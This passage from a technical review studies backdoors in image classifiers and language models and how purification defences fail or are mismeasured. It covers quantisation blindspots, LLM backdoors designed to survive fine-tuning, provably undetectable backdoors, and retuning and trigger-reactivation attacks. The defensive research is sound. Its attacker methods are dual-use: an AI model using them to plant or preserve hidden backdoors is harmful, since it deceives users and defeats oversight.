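A defender could instead inspect the compressed model, but many detection tools were designed for 32-bit weights. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) found that two detectors, ABS and MNTD, missed a plain white-square trigger in quantised models, although both should be able to detect such triggers.

*Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) reports that none of the five defences it tested detected a backdoor after 8-bit quantisation, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%. Four of the five had also detected nothing at full precision. The exception, Neural Cleanse, had detected the backdoor on both CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB road signs, so quantisation reduced the total from two detections in ten tests to none. The experiments used one BadNets patch and one network design, and they tested only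 detection. Even Fine-Pruning, which normally repairs models, was used only to flag those with too many dormant neurons.

Neural Cleanse also failed in an odd way. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the reconstructed trigger for the target class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. After 8-bit quantisation, the triggers for all classes had exactly the same size, 27.9. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding distorts the loss surface and leaves the search without useful gradients. The software may be a simpler explanation. The PyTorch function they used quantises linear layers but not convolutions, so in a ResNet-18 it changes only the final layer, and PyTorch's quantised layers don't normally pass gradients back to the input. The search may therefore have failed because it received no gradient at all. Their simulated 4-bit version does allow gradients, and Neural Cleanse still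 detected the backdoor there on GTSRB, which is consistent with this explanation. It failed on CIFAR-10, but there the rounding had also cut clean accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%.

Pandey and Ye recommend running defences before quantisation. That is sensible for a BadNets patch but helps an attacker with a conditional backdoor. Purifying at full precision also can't help if the attacker compresses the model. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack that plants a backdoor during quantisation, with an ASR of nearly 100% even at 8 bits. A defender needs to know how a purified model behaves in the form people will use, so Yang and colleagues' order of testing is more informative than a test at full precision alone.

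### Surviving later fine-tuning

Language-model attackers can also plan for fine-tuning, which users often do for their own purposes without suspecting a backdoor. Let L_b be the loss on the backdoor task, G_b its gradient, G_c the gradient of the user's clean task and η the step size. After one small step of clean training,

new L_b ≈ old L_b − η (G_b · G_c)

Clean training weakens the backdoor when the two gradients point in opposing directions (the product is negative) and reinforces it when they point in similar directions.

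*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes P-Trojan, an attack that uses a trigger chosen to make the gradients agree. In an experiment on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, gradient similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.20 for an ordinary backdoor and 0.60 for P-Trojan. Both started with an ASR of 100%. Fine-tuning on clean reviews reduced the ordinary backdoor's ASR to 70% but left P-Trojan's at 100%. Cui and colleagues report over 99% persistence on models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 families.

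The attacker does not need the user's data to prepare a backdoor for fine-tuning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied programming agents and kept the attacker's training tasks separate from the developer's. On a model with 7 billion parameters, clean fine-tuning cut an ordinary backdoor's ASR from 100% to 20%, while a backdoor prepared for fine-tuning kept an ASR of 74%. After further training with reinforcement learning, the rates were 20% and 76%. The advantage was smaller on a 30-billion-parameter model, where the ordinary backdoor's ASR was 7% after fine-tuning and the prepared one's was 37%. Planting the original backdoor had also cut the number of benchmark tasks that the larger model solved from 101 out of 300 to 20, which a careful buyer would probably notice.

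### Tests by the designers of a defence

Some recent papers test their own defences against attackers who plan for them. *GARD* (2026), which defends models that match images with text, tests two such attacks. The attacker simulates the purification during training in the first, and weakens the signals that guide the purification in the second. The ASR was between 97.01% and 99.84% before purification, and the paper reports that GARD effectively mitigated both attacks.

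In other cases, the attacker's attempt to evade purification damaged the model or the backdoor. *Plato's Form* describes an attacker who knows its method, ProtoPurify, and amplifies the backdoor in advance so that some of it survives suppression. Amplifying it by a factor of 1.5 reduced the language model's clean accuracy to 48.3%, and doubling it made the output incoherent, so the main test used a factor of 1.2. In tests of OrthoPurify, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports that a strict enough constraint on the attacker's weights reduced the ASR to at most 5.5% even without a defence.

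Such trade-offs favour defenders, but the OrthoPurify test also let the defender respond to the attack by lowering a key threshold from 50° to 20°, which a real defender wouldn't know to do. Defeating an attack designed by the method's own creators is also weaker evidence than surviving one designed by someone who wants to break the method.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Theorists have asked whether any defence could withstand attackers who plan for it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two main results under different conditions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

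The first applies to any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they exist. They make digital signatures possible, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether small changes to the input encode a valid signature. If they do, it outputs the attacker's answer; otherwise, it behaves like the original model. No efficient procedure that only queries the model can find even one input on which the two differ. The signature depends on the rest of the input, so this is an extreme input-dependent trigger, and seeing one triggered input doesn't help anybody forge another.

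The theorem does not cover a defender who reads the weights, where the backdoor's checking mechanism may be visible. A defender could also get rid of the backdoor by training a new network on the old one's outputs for ordinary inputs. Those outputs would be the same as a clean model's, so the backdoor would not carry over.

In the second result, the defender can see all the weights and the training data, but the model is much simpler. Its first layer computes random wave-like features, and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker tampers with the random numbers so that adding a secret vector to an input reverses nearly every feature. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, which cryptographers have linked to well-studied problems about lattices. Retraining the last layer would not help, because the reversal happens before it. Drawing new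 random features and training again would remove the backdoor, and would take little compute for such a small model.

Neither theorem shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor from full inspection in an ordinary deep network, where training changes every layer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to extend cryptographic undetectability to modern networks, but acknowledges that fine-tuning removes the backdoor if it runs long enough, because it then amounts to retraining.

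Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved that anyone can rewrite a network as one of similar size that gives identical outputs but has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. This would defeat plain fine-tuning, but a defender would see that training did nothing, and could disturb the weights before fine-tuning again or train a replacement network.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

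Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' 2024 work on oblivious defence relies on the structure of the true labels, which the attacker does not control. A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose that inputs are strings of bits and that the correct label f(x) says whether certain positions, unknown to the defender, contain an odd number of ones. For any string r,

f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r)

where ⊕ adds bits and drops the carry. To label a suspicious x, the defender picks r at random and asks the model about x ⊕ r and r. Each of these looks like a random string, so it is very unlikely to contain the trigger even if x does. If the model is wrong on 1% of random strings, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with 11 fresh choices of r and taking a majority vote brings the chance of error below one in ten million.

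The paper proves related results for labels that are close to a linear or polynomial function of real-valued inputs. These procedures correct the answer for one input at a time without changing the model, so they resemble input purification more than model purification. The procedure for Fourier-heavy functions instead builds a new, clean function for all inputs, which takes more computation. All of them need only query access to the model, but the model must be accurate on typical inputs.

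Image classification has no known structure of this kind. For example, the label of a stop sign does not follow from the label of random noise and the label of the same sign with that noise added. The theorems therefore give no guarantee for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

### Which backdoors a defender can catch in principle

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) modelled backdoor defence as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger and must change a function's output on it while changing the output on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender then receives a function and an input, and only has to decide whether the input is a trigger, not repair the function.

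A defender with unlimited computation can win reliably if and only if ε, the fraction of typical inputs that the backdoor affects, is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks, it grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights. A ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one in 11 million typical inputs. A rare trigger might meet that condition, but nobody could run the defence used in the proof on such a network.

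With realistic limits on computation, the defender can still win for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn, and for some classes that are harder to learn. But if one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can win for all programs of reasonable size. This obfuscation scrambles code so that two programs with the same behaviour become indistinguishable. A large enough neural network can imitate any such program, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works on every network. However, the proof uses deliberately obfuscated functions, and ordinary training may never produce anything like them.

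The positive results are also for randomly chosen triggers. A real attacker picks the trigger deliberately, as in BadNets, Grond and the signature construction, so even these results don't directly cover those attacks.

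## Does a good score show that the backdoor is gone?

A low ASR and a small drop in clean accuracy show that a purified model mostly ignores the original trigger and still does its ordinary task, but not that the backdoor is gone. In experiments from 2024, purified image classifiers quickly relearned their backdoors from a handful of triggered images, while models that had never had a backdoor did not learn one this way. In a language model, a low ASR may only mean that the model now words the attacker's output differently. The drop in clean accuracy is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how well the attacker trained the model.

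### Retraining a purified model on a few triggered images

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* tests purified models with a retuning attack, which trains them for five more epochs on 1,000 images. Most of these images are clean, to keep the model accurate. The rest carry the original trigger and the target label. Their number is less than 1% of the number of poisoned images the attacker used, which means fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning.

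The researchers tried this on models purified with ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, ISSBA and a clean-label attack, and the datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. All five defences had achieved a very low ASR, but the backdoor came back within a few epochs after each of them. Retuning brought ASR back up to about 82% on average after ANP and about 85% after FST.

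Two controls make this result informative. Models trained without any poison kept a low ASR after the same retuning, so the small dataset was not enough to plant a new backdoor. Retuning also had little effect after exact purification, which fine-tunes on the real trigger with correct labels. With ResNet18 and 5% poisoning, average ASR rose only from 1.34% to 2.22%. A model that once had a backdoor can therefore resist retuning, at least if the defender knows the trigger.

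To find out why the other methods did worse, the researchers mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the purified model, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

At t = 1 the mixture is the purified model, and lowering t moves it back towards the backdoored one. After exact purification, the backdoor stayed inactive until t fell below 0.2. With the practical methods, the ASR passed 20% once more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored model. These methods seem to stop at the first weights that give a low ASR, which are still fairly close to weights that give a high ASR.

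The proposed remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to push the model further away:

min over W of [ average of ℓ(f(x; W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖), y) ]

At each step, PAM moves a distance ρ from the current weights back towards the backdoored model, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the current weights. PAM is similar to FT-SAM, except that it always shifts the weights towards the backdoored model before calculating the gradient. It trains on clean images and images carrying a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels.

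PAM did much better than the five earlier defences. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 and 5% poisoning, its average ASR was 2.24% after purification and 4.55% after retuning. On Tiny ImageNet, retuning raised the average from 1.56% to 7.48%, and the ASR for ISSBA reached 14.26%. The paper reports a loss of clean accuracy of around 2%, which is right for CIFAR-10, but the average loss on Tiny ImageNet was nearly five points.

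Later work gives stronger evidence for the problem than for the remedy. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* applied the retuning attack after BTI-DBF, ANP and SAU, and the ASR rose above 80% in most cases. It also argues that PAM is limited by the quality of the triggers that BTI-DBF reconstructs, which makes it less effective against backdoors that are harder to separate from the ordinary task. The paper reports that its own method, BI-BAU, keeps the ASR low after reactivation.

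Retuning is more useful as a test than as an attack, because someone who can retrain a deployed model could plant any backdoor they liked. The closest realistic case is probably a user who fine-tunes a purified model on new data that happens to contain a few of the attacker's poisoned images.

The test also needs to be run on a model that never had a backdoor, for comparison. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) used five poisoned examples to retune language models that had backdoors in their LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that adapt a model to a task. After one epoch, models treated with most of the standard defences they tested had an ASR of 91.7% to 100%. But a clean base model with a new adapter also reached 100% after two epochs, so testing only after the second epoch would have wrongly indicated that it had a backdoor.

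The models differed mainly in how fast they learned. The loss in the first epoch was 0.399 for a purified adapter and 2.270 for a new one. Full removal should therefore make a model relearn the backdoor no faster than a clean model would learn it. A stricter standard would require something other than removal. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports that speed also differed between methods in a vision-language model, with ASR rising more slowly for OrthoPurify than for Fine-Pruning or CLP.

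### Changing the trigger instead of the model

An attacker who can't change the purified model can still change the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu tried this against six defences in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024). The six include FT-SAM, which Zhu and Wu helped design, and SAU, which Wu helped design.

They first looked for traces of the backdoor inside the purified models. Their backdoor existence coefficient starts with the neurons in the backdoored model that respond most to the trigger. It then measures how similar those neurons' activations on triggered images are in two models. Let S(D) be the similarity between the defended model and the backdoored one, S(C) the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored one, and S(A) the backdoored model's similarity to itself. The coefficient is

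average over layers of [ (S(D) − S(C)) / (S(A) − S(C)) ]

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. Many defended models had an attack success rate near zero but a high coefficient. FST's coefficient was notably high, perhaps because FST reinitialises the final layer, which cuts the backdoor off from the output without removing it from earlier layers. SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU had lower coefficients.

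Zhu and colleagues then searched for a small change to the trigger, the same for every image, that would make the backdoor work again. No pixel could change by more than 5% of its range. They tested one attacker who can see the weights and use gradients, and another who can only send images to the model and read its scores, with up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives average ASRs, in per cent, over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18. The last row shows the results of the same search on models that never had a backdoor.

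| Defence | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights visible | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18 | 97.62 | 71.64 |
| NAD | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 |
| I-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 |
| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| Clean model | – | 85.00 | 56.98 |

The last row affects how to interpret the others, because a search that succeeds 85% of the time on a clean model is mostly finding an ordinary adversarial perturbation. When attackers could only query the model, models purified with SAU or FST were harder to attack than clean ones.

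Zhu and colleagues conclude that defended models are significantly more vulnerable than clean ones. With visible weights, the averages are 93.92% for defended models and 85.00% for clean ones; with queries, they are 59.93% and 56.98%. But the averages for defended models include backdoors that the defence never removed. Neural Cleanse, for instance, did not change the ASR of Blended, LF, ISSBA and WaNet. For the four defences with a low original ASR, the averages are 92.2% with visible weights and 58.5% with queries, so on this network the difference between defended and clean models almost disappears with queries.

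The Tiny ImageNet results support their conclusion better. With visible weights, the search reached 71.04% on defended models and 39.76% on clean ones. With queries, it reached 40.81% and 14.02% respectively. The gap is much larger here, although some of it may also come from backdoors that survived the defence.

A third version of the attack prepares the altered trigger on purified models that the attacker has made. In the May 2024 version of the paper, this attack's results on FT-SAM match the white-box results on I-BAU to two decimal places for all seven attacks, so one of the two columns is probably a copying error.

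The superficial-safety study has its own way of altering the trigger, and it tries harder to rule out ordinary adversarial perturbations. Its query-based attack trains a generator φ that makes a separate perturbation for each image. The aim is for the purified model to respond to the perturbed image as a retuned copy would respond to the original:

min over φ of average [ distance(f_retuned(x), f_purified(x + εφ(x))) + α ℓ(f_exact(x + εφ(x)), y) ]

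The second term penalises perturbations that fool a model repaired by exact purification, which stands in for a clean model. When the researchers left this term out, the perturbations also fooled clean models. With both terms, the attack success rate on purified CIFAR-10 models rose by 66.13 points on average but stayed low on clean models. The perturbations also had little effect on images without the original trigger.

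That is better evidence of a surviving backdoor than Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, but it is not conclusive, because the objective rewards the generator for leaving clean images and a near-clean model unaffected. The claim that the attack needs only queries is also slightly overstated, since the objective uses a retuned copy of the purified model, and making one appears to require the weights. When the attacker prepared perturbations on one defence and used them against others, the average ASR was 32.1%.

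The altered trigger doesn't have to resemble the original. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal representations of clean and triggered images to estimate the direction in which the trigger moves them. They then look for new patterns that move an image's representation in that direction and make the model assign the image to the target class. They report that such patterns often work after a defence has neutralised the training trigger, and they prove that backdoor training inevitably creates them. Because the patterns must match the backdoor's direction, they are less likely to be ordinary adversarial perturbations, but showing how much of their effect comes from the backdoor would still require a comparison with a clean model.

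### When the ASR counts only one phrase

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so it is clear whether a triggered image got the attacker's label. A language model can produce the attacker's output in many wordings, which makes success harder to judge. A 2026 forum post shows how much this can matter. Its author repeated experiments from *Backdoor Attribution*, a paper on locating and controlling backdoors in language models, and graded the answers in more detail.

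The author trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse any request that contained the phrase "Current Year: 2024". The ASR counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained one exact sentence of refusal. Two removal methods from the paper were tested:

- Ablation switches off the attention heads most responsible for the refusal. (Attention heads are the parts of the network that pass information between words.) To rank them, the method measures how much likelier the refusal becomes on an ordinary prompt when a head's average activation on triggered prompts replaces its normal one.
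- The backdoor-vector method adds up the average activations of the top-ranked heads on triggered prompts and subtracts the result from one layer of the model.

Each test used 256 prompts that were not in the training data. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded every answer as good, strange, wrong or a refusal. The author compared 280 of these grades with their own and found 24 disagreements. After reviewing them, the author concluded that the grader was wrong in 13 cases and that they themselves were wrong in 11, which gives the grader an accuracy of 95.4%. The review was not blind, because the author had read the grader's reasoning.

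Ablation on Llama-2 had seemed to remove about 30% of the backdoor, but under the new grading it removed about 1%. With 32 attention heads switched off, 58 of the 256 answers began with a variation such as "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", and the exact-match test had counted all of them as repaired.

To compare the two ways of scoring, the author defined a behavioural ASR:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share of good answers expected without the backdoor)

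For Llama-2 with the backdoor vector, 30.47% of the answers to triggered prompts were good, compared with an expected 65.63%. The behavioural ASR was therefore 1 − 0.3047/0.6563, or 53.6%. It had fallen by about 46% from 100% before removal, while the exact-match ASR had fallen by 95%. For Qwen2.5, the behavioural ASR fell by 28% and the exact-match ASR by 75%.

On Llama-2, exact-match ASR was also a bad way to choose the layer for the intervention, because it would have left almost all of the harm in place. The score was best when the vector was subtracted at layer 20, but 69.5% of the answers there were the usual refusal without its opening "I am". Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers, and the 46% figure comes from the best layer.

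The behavioural ASR is biased in the other direction because it counts every answer that isn't good as a successful attack. If the removal method damages the model so that it makes mistakes, the ASR rises even if the backdoor is gone. It is closer to robust accuracy, which counts triggered images that get their correct label, than to a pure measure of whether the backdoor survives. The post also reports refusals and wrong answers separately, which avoids this confusion.

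One person did this study on two models, with one trigger and one kind of harmful output, and it has not been peer reviewed. The exact percentages may not carry over to other backdoors. But the fault in the exact-match test is clear from the answers, and any evaluation that searches for a fixed string could have the same fault.

### What a defence costs when there is nothing to remove

Xu and colleagues argue that the drop in clean accuracy, the usual measure of how much a defence harms a model, mixes several factors. A defence may lower the accuracy of any model, backdoored or not, and a poorly trained model has less accuracy to lose.

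Xu and colleagues' method, TARE, runs the same defence on a "never-poisoned twin", a model trained with the same recipe, learning-rate schedule and random seed. The accuracy the twin loses is the tare, named after the container weight that a scale subtracts. BackdoorBench's code doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins in experiments that used it had up to ten poisoned images. They used a twin only if its attack success rate was below 5%. Twins with no poisoned images gave results within 0.35 points of these.

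The reported loss of clean accuracy is then the tare plus whatever poisoning adds. The table shows these losses on BadNets in percentage points, averaged over up to 11 seeds.

| Defence | Loss on the backdoored model | Loss on the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

SAU and I-BAU reduced accuracy more in the twins, which had no backdoor, than in the backdoored models. This is partly because the twins started about two points higher and so had more accuracy to lose.

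For someone who purifies models as a precaution, the twin's loss may be the more relevant number. If a model has a backdoor with probability p, the expected cost is

(1 − p) × loss on the twin + p × loss on the backdoored model

With I-BAU and a 10% chance of a backdoor, the expected loss in accuracy is 0.9 × 5.70 + 0.1 × 3.85, or about 5.5 points, well above the 3.85 that a benchmark would measure. The loss also depends on the amount of clean data. In a separate experiment on models without a backdoor, Fine-Pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the training data and by 0.28 with all of it.

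### A learning rate that never falls

The starting point matters most for WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP, which reduces the number of colours in an image. BackdoorBench usually lowers the learning rate gradually over 100 epochs. For these three attacks, it instead uses a schedule that lowers the rate in steps, starting at epoch 100, but training ends then, so the rate never falls. The attacks' original code has the same steps but trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs.

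The resulting models are undertrained, and they nearly always have the lowest starting accuracy on the public CIFAR leaderboards. Fine-tuning appears to improve them because it does some of the training that the attacker left out.

Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping only the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The table gives the twins' average loss over fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD, with 11 seeds per row and negative values indicating a gain.

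| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before defence (%) | Twin's loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (BackdoorBench's setting) | 91.50 | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Falls gradually | 94.18 | +0.78 |
| BadNets | Falls gradually (BackdoorBench's setting) | 93.71 | +0.50 |
| BadNets | Never falls | 91.09 | −2.08 |

For both attacks, whether the gain is positive or negative depends on the learning-rate schedule. The twins have no working backdoor, so their gains can't come from removing one. On the backdoored WaNet models, the apparent gain shrank from 3.07 points to 0.25 points when the learning rate fell normally.

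Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and found two whose claims to preserve or improve accuracy depend on these undertrained models. One, on a method called CGD, reports a 3.4% improvement on WaNet. When Xu and colleagues ran its code on WaNet twins, accuracy rose by 2.43 points with the original schedule and fell by 0.41 with the corrected one. The defence effectiveness rate makes such cases harder to notice because it treats a gain in accuracy the same as no change.

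TARE leaves the ranking of defences within one attack essentially unchanged, because all the defences start from the same model and its starting accuracy cancels out when they are compared. Correcting WaNet's schedule did change the order of 3 of the 28 pairs of defences, but none of those pairs had a clear order across seeds beforehand. The correction matters when comparing accuracy losses between attacks, averaging them across attacks, or claiming that a defence is better than using no defence.

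TARE also does not isolate the effect of removal on accuracy. The backdoored model and the twin start at different accuracies, and how much of the difference is due to removal depends on why the starting accuracies differ. Input-Aware has no direct test of the schedule because none of the five twins that Xu and colleagues trained had an ASR low enough to serve as a control. The experiments also used only small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

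Overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class, even when it is compared with the right baseline. If a defence lowers accuracy on one of ten equally common classes by 20 points and doesn't affect the others, overall accuracy falls by only two points. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* therefore compares accuracy on each class before and after repair.

### Checks for a convincing removal result

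A defence may change how fast a model learns or how easily a small perturbation fools it, even if there was no backdoor to remove. A never-poisoned twin can serve as a control for both numbers if it goes through the same defence and then the same reactivation attempt as the backdoored model. The image-classifier studies above used a slightly different control, comparing purified models with clean models. Outside a laboratory, a defender can't build an exact twin without knowing which examples were poisoned, but another clean model trained the same way is often close enough. For fine-tuning, NAD, Fine-Pruning and SAU, Xu and colleagues found that this substitution changed the estimated performance loss by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average.

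Researchers should try to reactivate the backdoor by fine-tuning the defended model on very few triggered examples, measuring the attack success rate after each epoch, and by searching for altered triggers that still work. If a matching model that never had the backdoor becomes vulnerable just as quickly under the same tests, the result is weak evidence that the backdoor survived.

Evaluators need to grade outputs against what the model would have produced without the trigger. Robust accuracy does this for a classifier, but a person or a second model has to read a language model's answers, preferably without being told which defence produced them.

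Both the attack and the defence need to be run with several seeds, because the results of each vary between runs. Even with 11 seeds per defence, Xu and colleagues' 95% interval for the accuracy a twin loses is 3.99 to 7.42 points with I-BAU and 0.39 to 4.60 points with ANP. With BackdoorBench's own WaNet settings, the attack reached 90% ASR in only 8 of 11 training runs. Xu and colleagues' experiments with the benchmark took at least 328 GPU-hours on networks that are small by current standards, so the same checks would take far more compute on a large model.

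## Do the methods hold on large image datasets and vision transformers?

On ImageNet-1K, the two purification methods in the largest comparison, NAD and I-BAU, reduced clean accuracy to about 2% or less on average. The comparison used default settings, so the methods might work after retuning. Results for vision transformers (ViTs), which split an image into patches instead of sliding filters over it, are fewer and mixed. Two recent methods removed some backdoors from ViTs, but one of them left the Input-Aware attack working on about 70% of triggered images.

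### The largest comparison

In their survey, Abad and colleagues found that few papers had tested defences on ImageNet-1K and that the choice of networks and attacks was similarly narrow. Most papers tried one to three kinds of network, typically from the ResNet family. BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks, and the five most common all dated from 2021 or earlier. Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence, and about 5% reported running time.

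They then ran their own experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one transformer (ViT-B/16). The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and some models were not poisoned. The paper lists 16 defences, which matches the abstract, but the main text gives the number as 15. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

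Few of these defences are purification methods. Most filter the training data, change how the model trains, or flag suspicious inputs. Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN appear only as detectors. The only repair methods described earlier that appear here are NAD, which copies a fine-tuned teacher, and I-BAU, which trains against one shared perturbation. The comparison has no ImageNet-1K results for plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM, Fine-Pruning, ANP, CLP or SAU.

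The table shows clean accuracy and ASR in per cent, averaged over networks and attacks. It includes Metasift, the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K. The row without a defence is a simple average over the four networks.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, no poison (CA) | CIFAR-100, 5% poison (CA / ASR) | ImageNet-1K, no poison (CA) | ImageNet-1K, 5% poison (CA / ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | – | 69.4 | – |
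| NAD | 68.3 | 61.8 / 20.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 | 38.6 / 25.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 / 4.4 |
| Metasift | 12.6 | 12.2 / 47.5 | 70.9 | 71.1 / 0.5 |

NAD gave the best overall balance on CIFAR-100, although it lowered accuracy by more than ten points on models without a backdoor. I-BAU halved accuracy on the same dataset. On ImageNet-1K, both methods made the model unusable whether or not it had a backdoor.

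NAD's ASR of 50% on ImageNet-1K is probably a side effect of this collapse. With a thousand classes of equal size, a model that gives every image the same label is right 0.1% of the time. Its ASR is 100% if that label is the target class and zero otherwise. NAD's average ASRs of 50% on models without poison and 42.9%, or three in seven, at a poisoning rate of 0.5% also fit this explanation. I-BAU's low ASR is no more meaningful, since a model that is wrong on 98% of clean images is of little use with or without a backdoor.

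Metasift searches a poisoned training set for a clean subset before training, so someone who has only a downloaded model can't use it. A defender who has the training data could perhaps use the subset as the clean images for NAD or fine-tuning, but the comparison did not test that combination.

Metasift's results also suggest that larger datasets are not always harder for a defence. The method succeeded on a larger dataset but reached only about 12% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, even without an attack. One possible reason is that CIFAR-100 has just 500 training images per class, so a small clean subset may not be enough to train on. But the method's settings may matter as much as the data.

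Compatibility Clustering, AIBD and PDB did not finish within the ten-hour limit, and some ImageNet-1K runs failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. PDB, a training-time defence, had been among the best on MNIST and CIFAR-100.

### Weak attacks on large datasets

WaNet, the only one of the five attacks that was discussed earlier as input-dependent, was weak on the two harder datasets. Before any defence, its average ASR was above 99% on two of the four networks on MNIST. Depending on the network, it was between 34% and 48% on CIFAR-100 and between 48% and 68% on ImageNet-1K. Nguyen and Tran had reported 99.55% on CIFAR-10. The averages include low poisoning rates, which may explain part of the difference. Because WaNet's ASR was so low before any defence, an ASR of 45% after a defence could mean that the defence did nothing.

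On ImageNet-1K, Metasift kept the attack success rates of BadNets, Blended and WaNet at or below 0.7%, while models treated with NAD and I-BAU lost nearly all their accuracy on clean images. Abad and colleagues conclude that a defence's ability to scale matters much more on this dataset than the type of trigger. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that WaNet is harder to remove than a fixed patch on a large dataset, but they don't show that it is easy to remove either.

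Narcissus, published in 2023, is a clean-label attack. The attacker adds faint noise to images from the target class and leaves their correct labels unchanged. The noise is optimised to push another model strongly towards predicting the target class. During training, the victim's model learns to rely on the same noise, which the attacker can later add to images from other classes. The published attack optimises one pattern for the whole target class, although Abad and colleagues list the trigger as sample-specific. Results on Narcissus are therefore better evidence about clean-label poisoning than about input-dependent triggers.

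On CIFAR-100 without any defence, Narcissus had an average ASR of 61% to 84% on the convolutional networks and 47% on the ViT. NAD and PDB reduced the ASR of simpler triggers to 1% or less, with clean accuracy of 60% to 70%, but Narcissus evaded most of the defences. AIBD and Metasift stopped it only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace, a training-time defence, gave the best compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%. Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN also failed to detect successful Narcissus backdoors. The Narcissus trigger, like Grond's, resembles features of the target class, which may make the backdoor hard to separate from the ordinary task.

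The ImageNet-1K results don't test this, because Narcissus had an ASR below 2% on every network. A clean-label attacker can only poison images from the target class, which makes up about 0.1% of a dataset with a thousand equal classes. Even poisoning the whole class would give a lower poisoning rate than the other attacks used. AdvDoor, which adds the same adversarial pattern to every image, also had an ASR near zero. The ImageNet-1K comparison therefore includes only two static attacks that worked and WaNet, which partly worked.

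### What default settings can show

For fairness, Abad and colleagues used the default settings in each defence's official code. They accept that this probably made several defences look worse than they are, which seems especially likely for NAD and I-BAU on ImageNet-1K. A defender with clean images could see that accuracy had fallen to almost nothing and would try smaller training steps. Setting NAD's weight β too high also badly damages clean accuracy, as BackdoorBench found on much smaller datasets.

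Settings that preserve accuracy might still leave the backdoor in place, though, and a defender without triggered images couldn't tell. The collapse on ImageNet-1K is a good reason not to run published code unchanged on a larger dataset, but it is weak evidence of how NAD or I-BAU could perform with careful tuning.

Even an untuned comparison has some noise. When the researchers repeated a BadNets experiment ten times on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. On ImageNet-1K, the unattacked ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 57.72%, about six to seven points lower than the attacked ones. Poisoning should not improve accuracy, so these runs probably differed in something besides the poisoning.

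### What changes inside a vision transformer

A ViT cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches of P by P pixels, which gives

N = HW / P²

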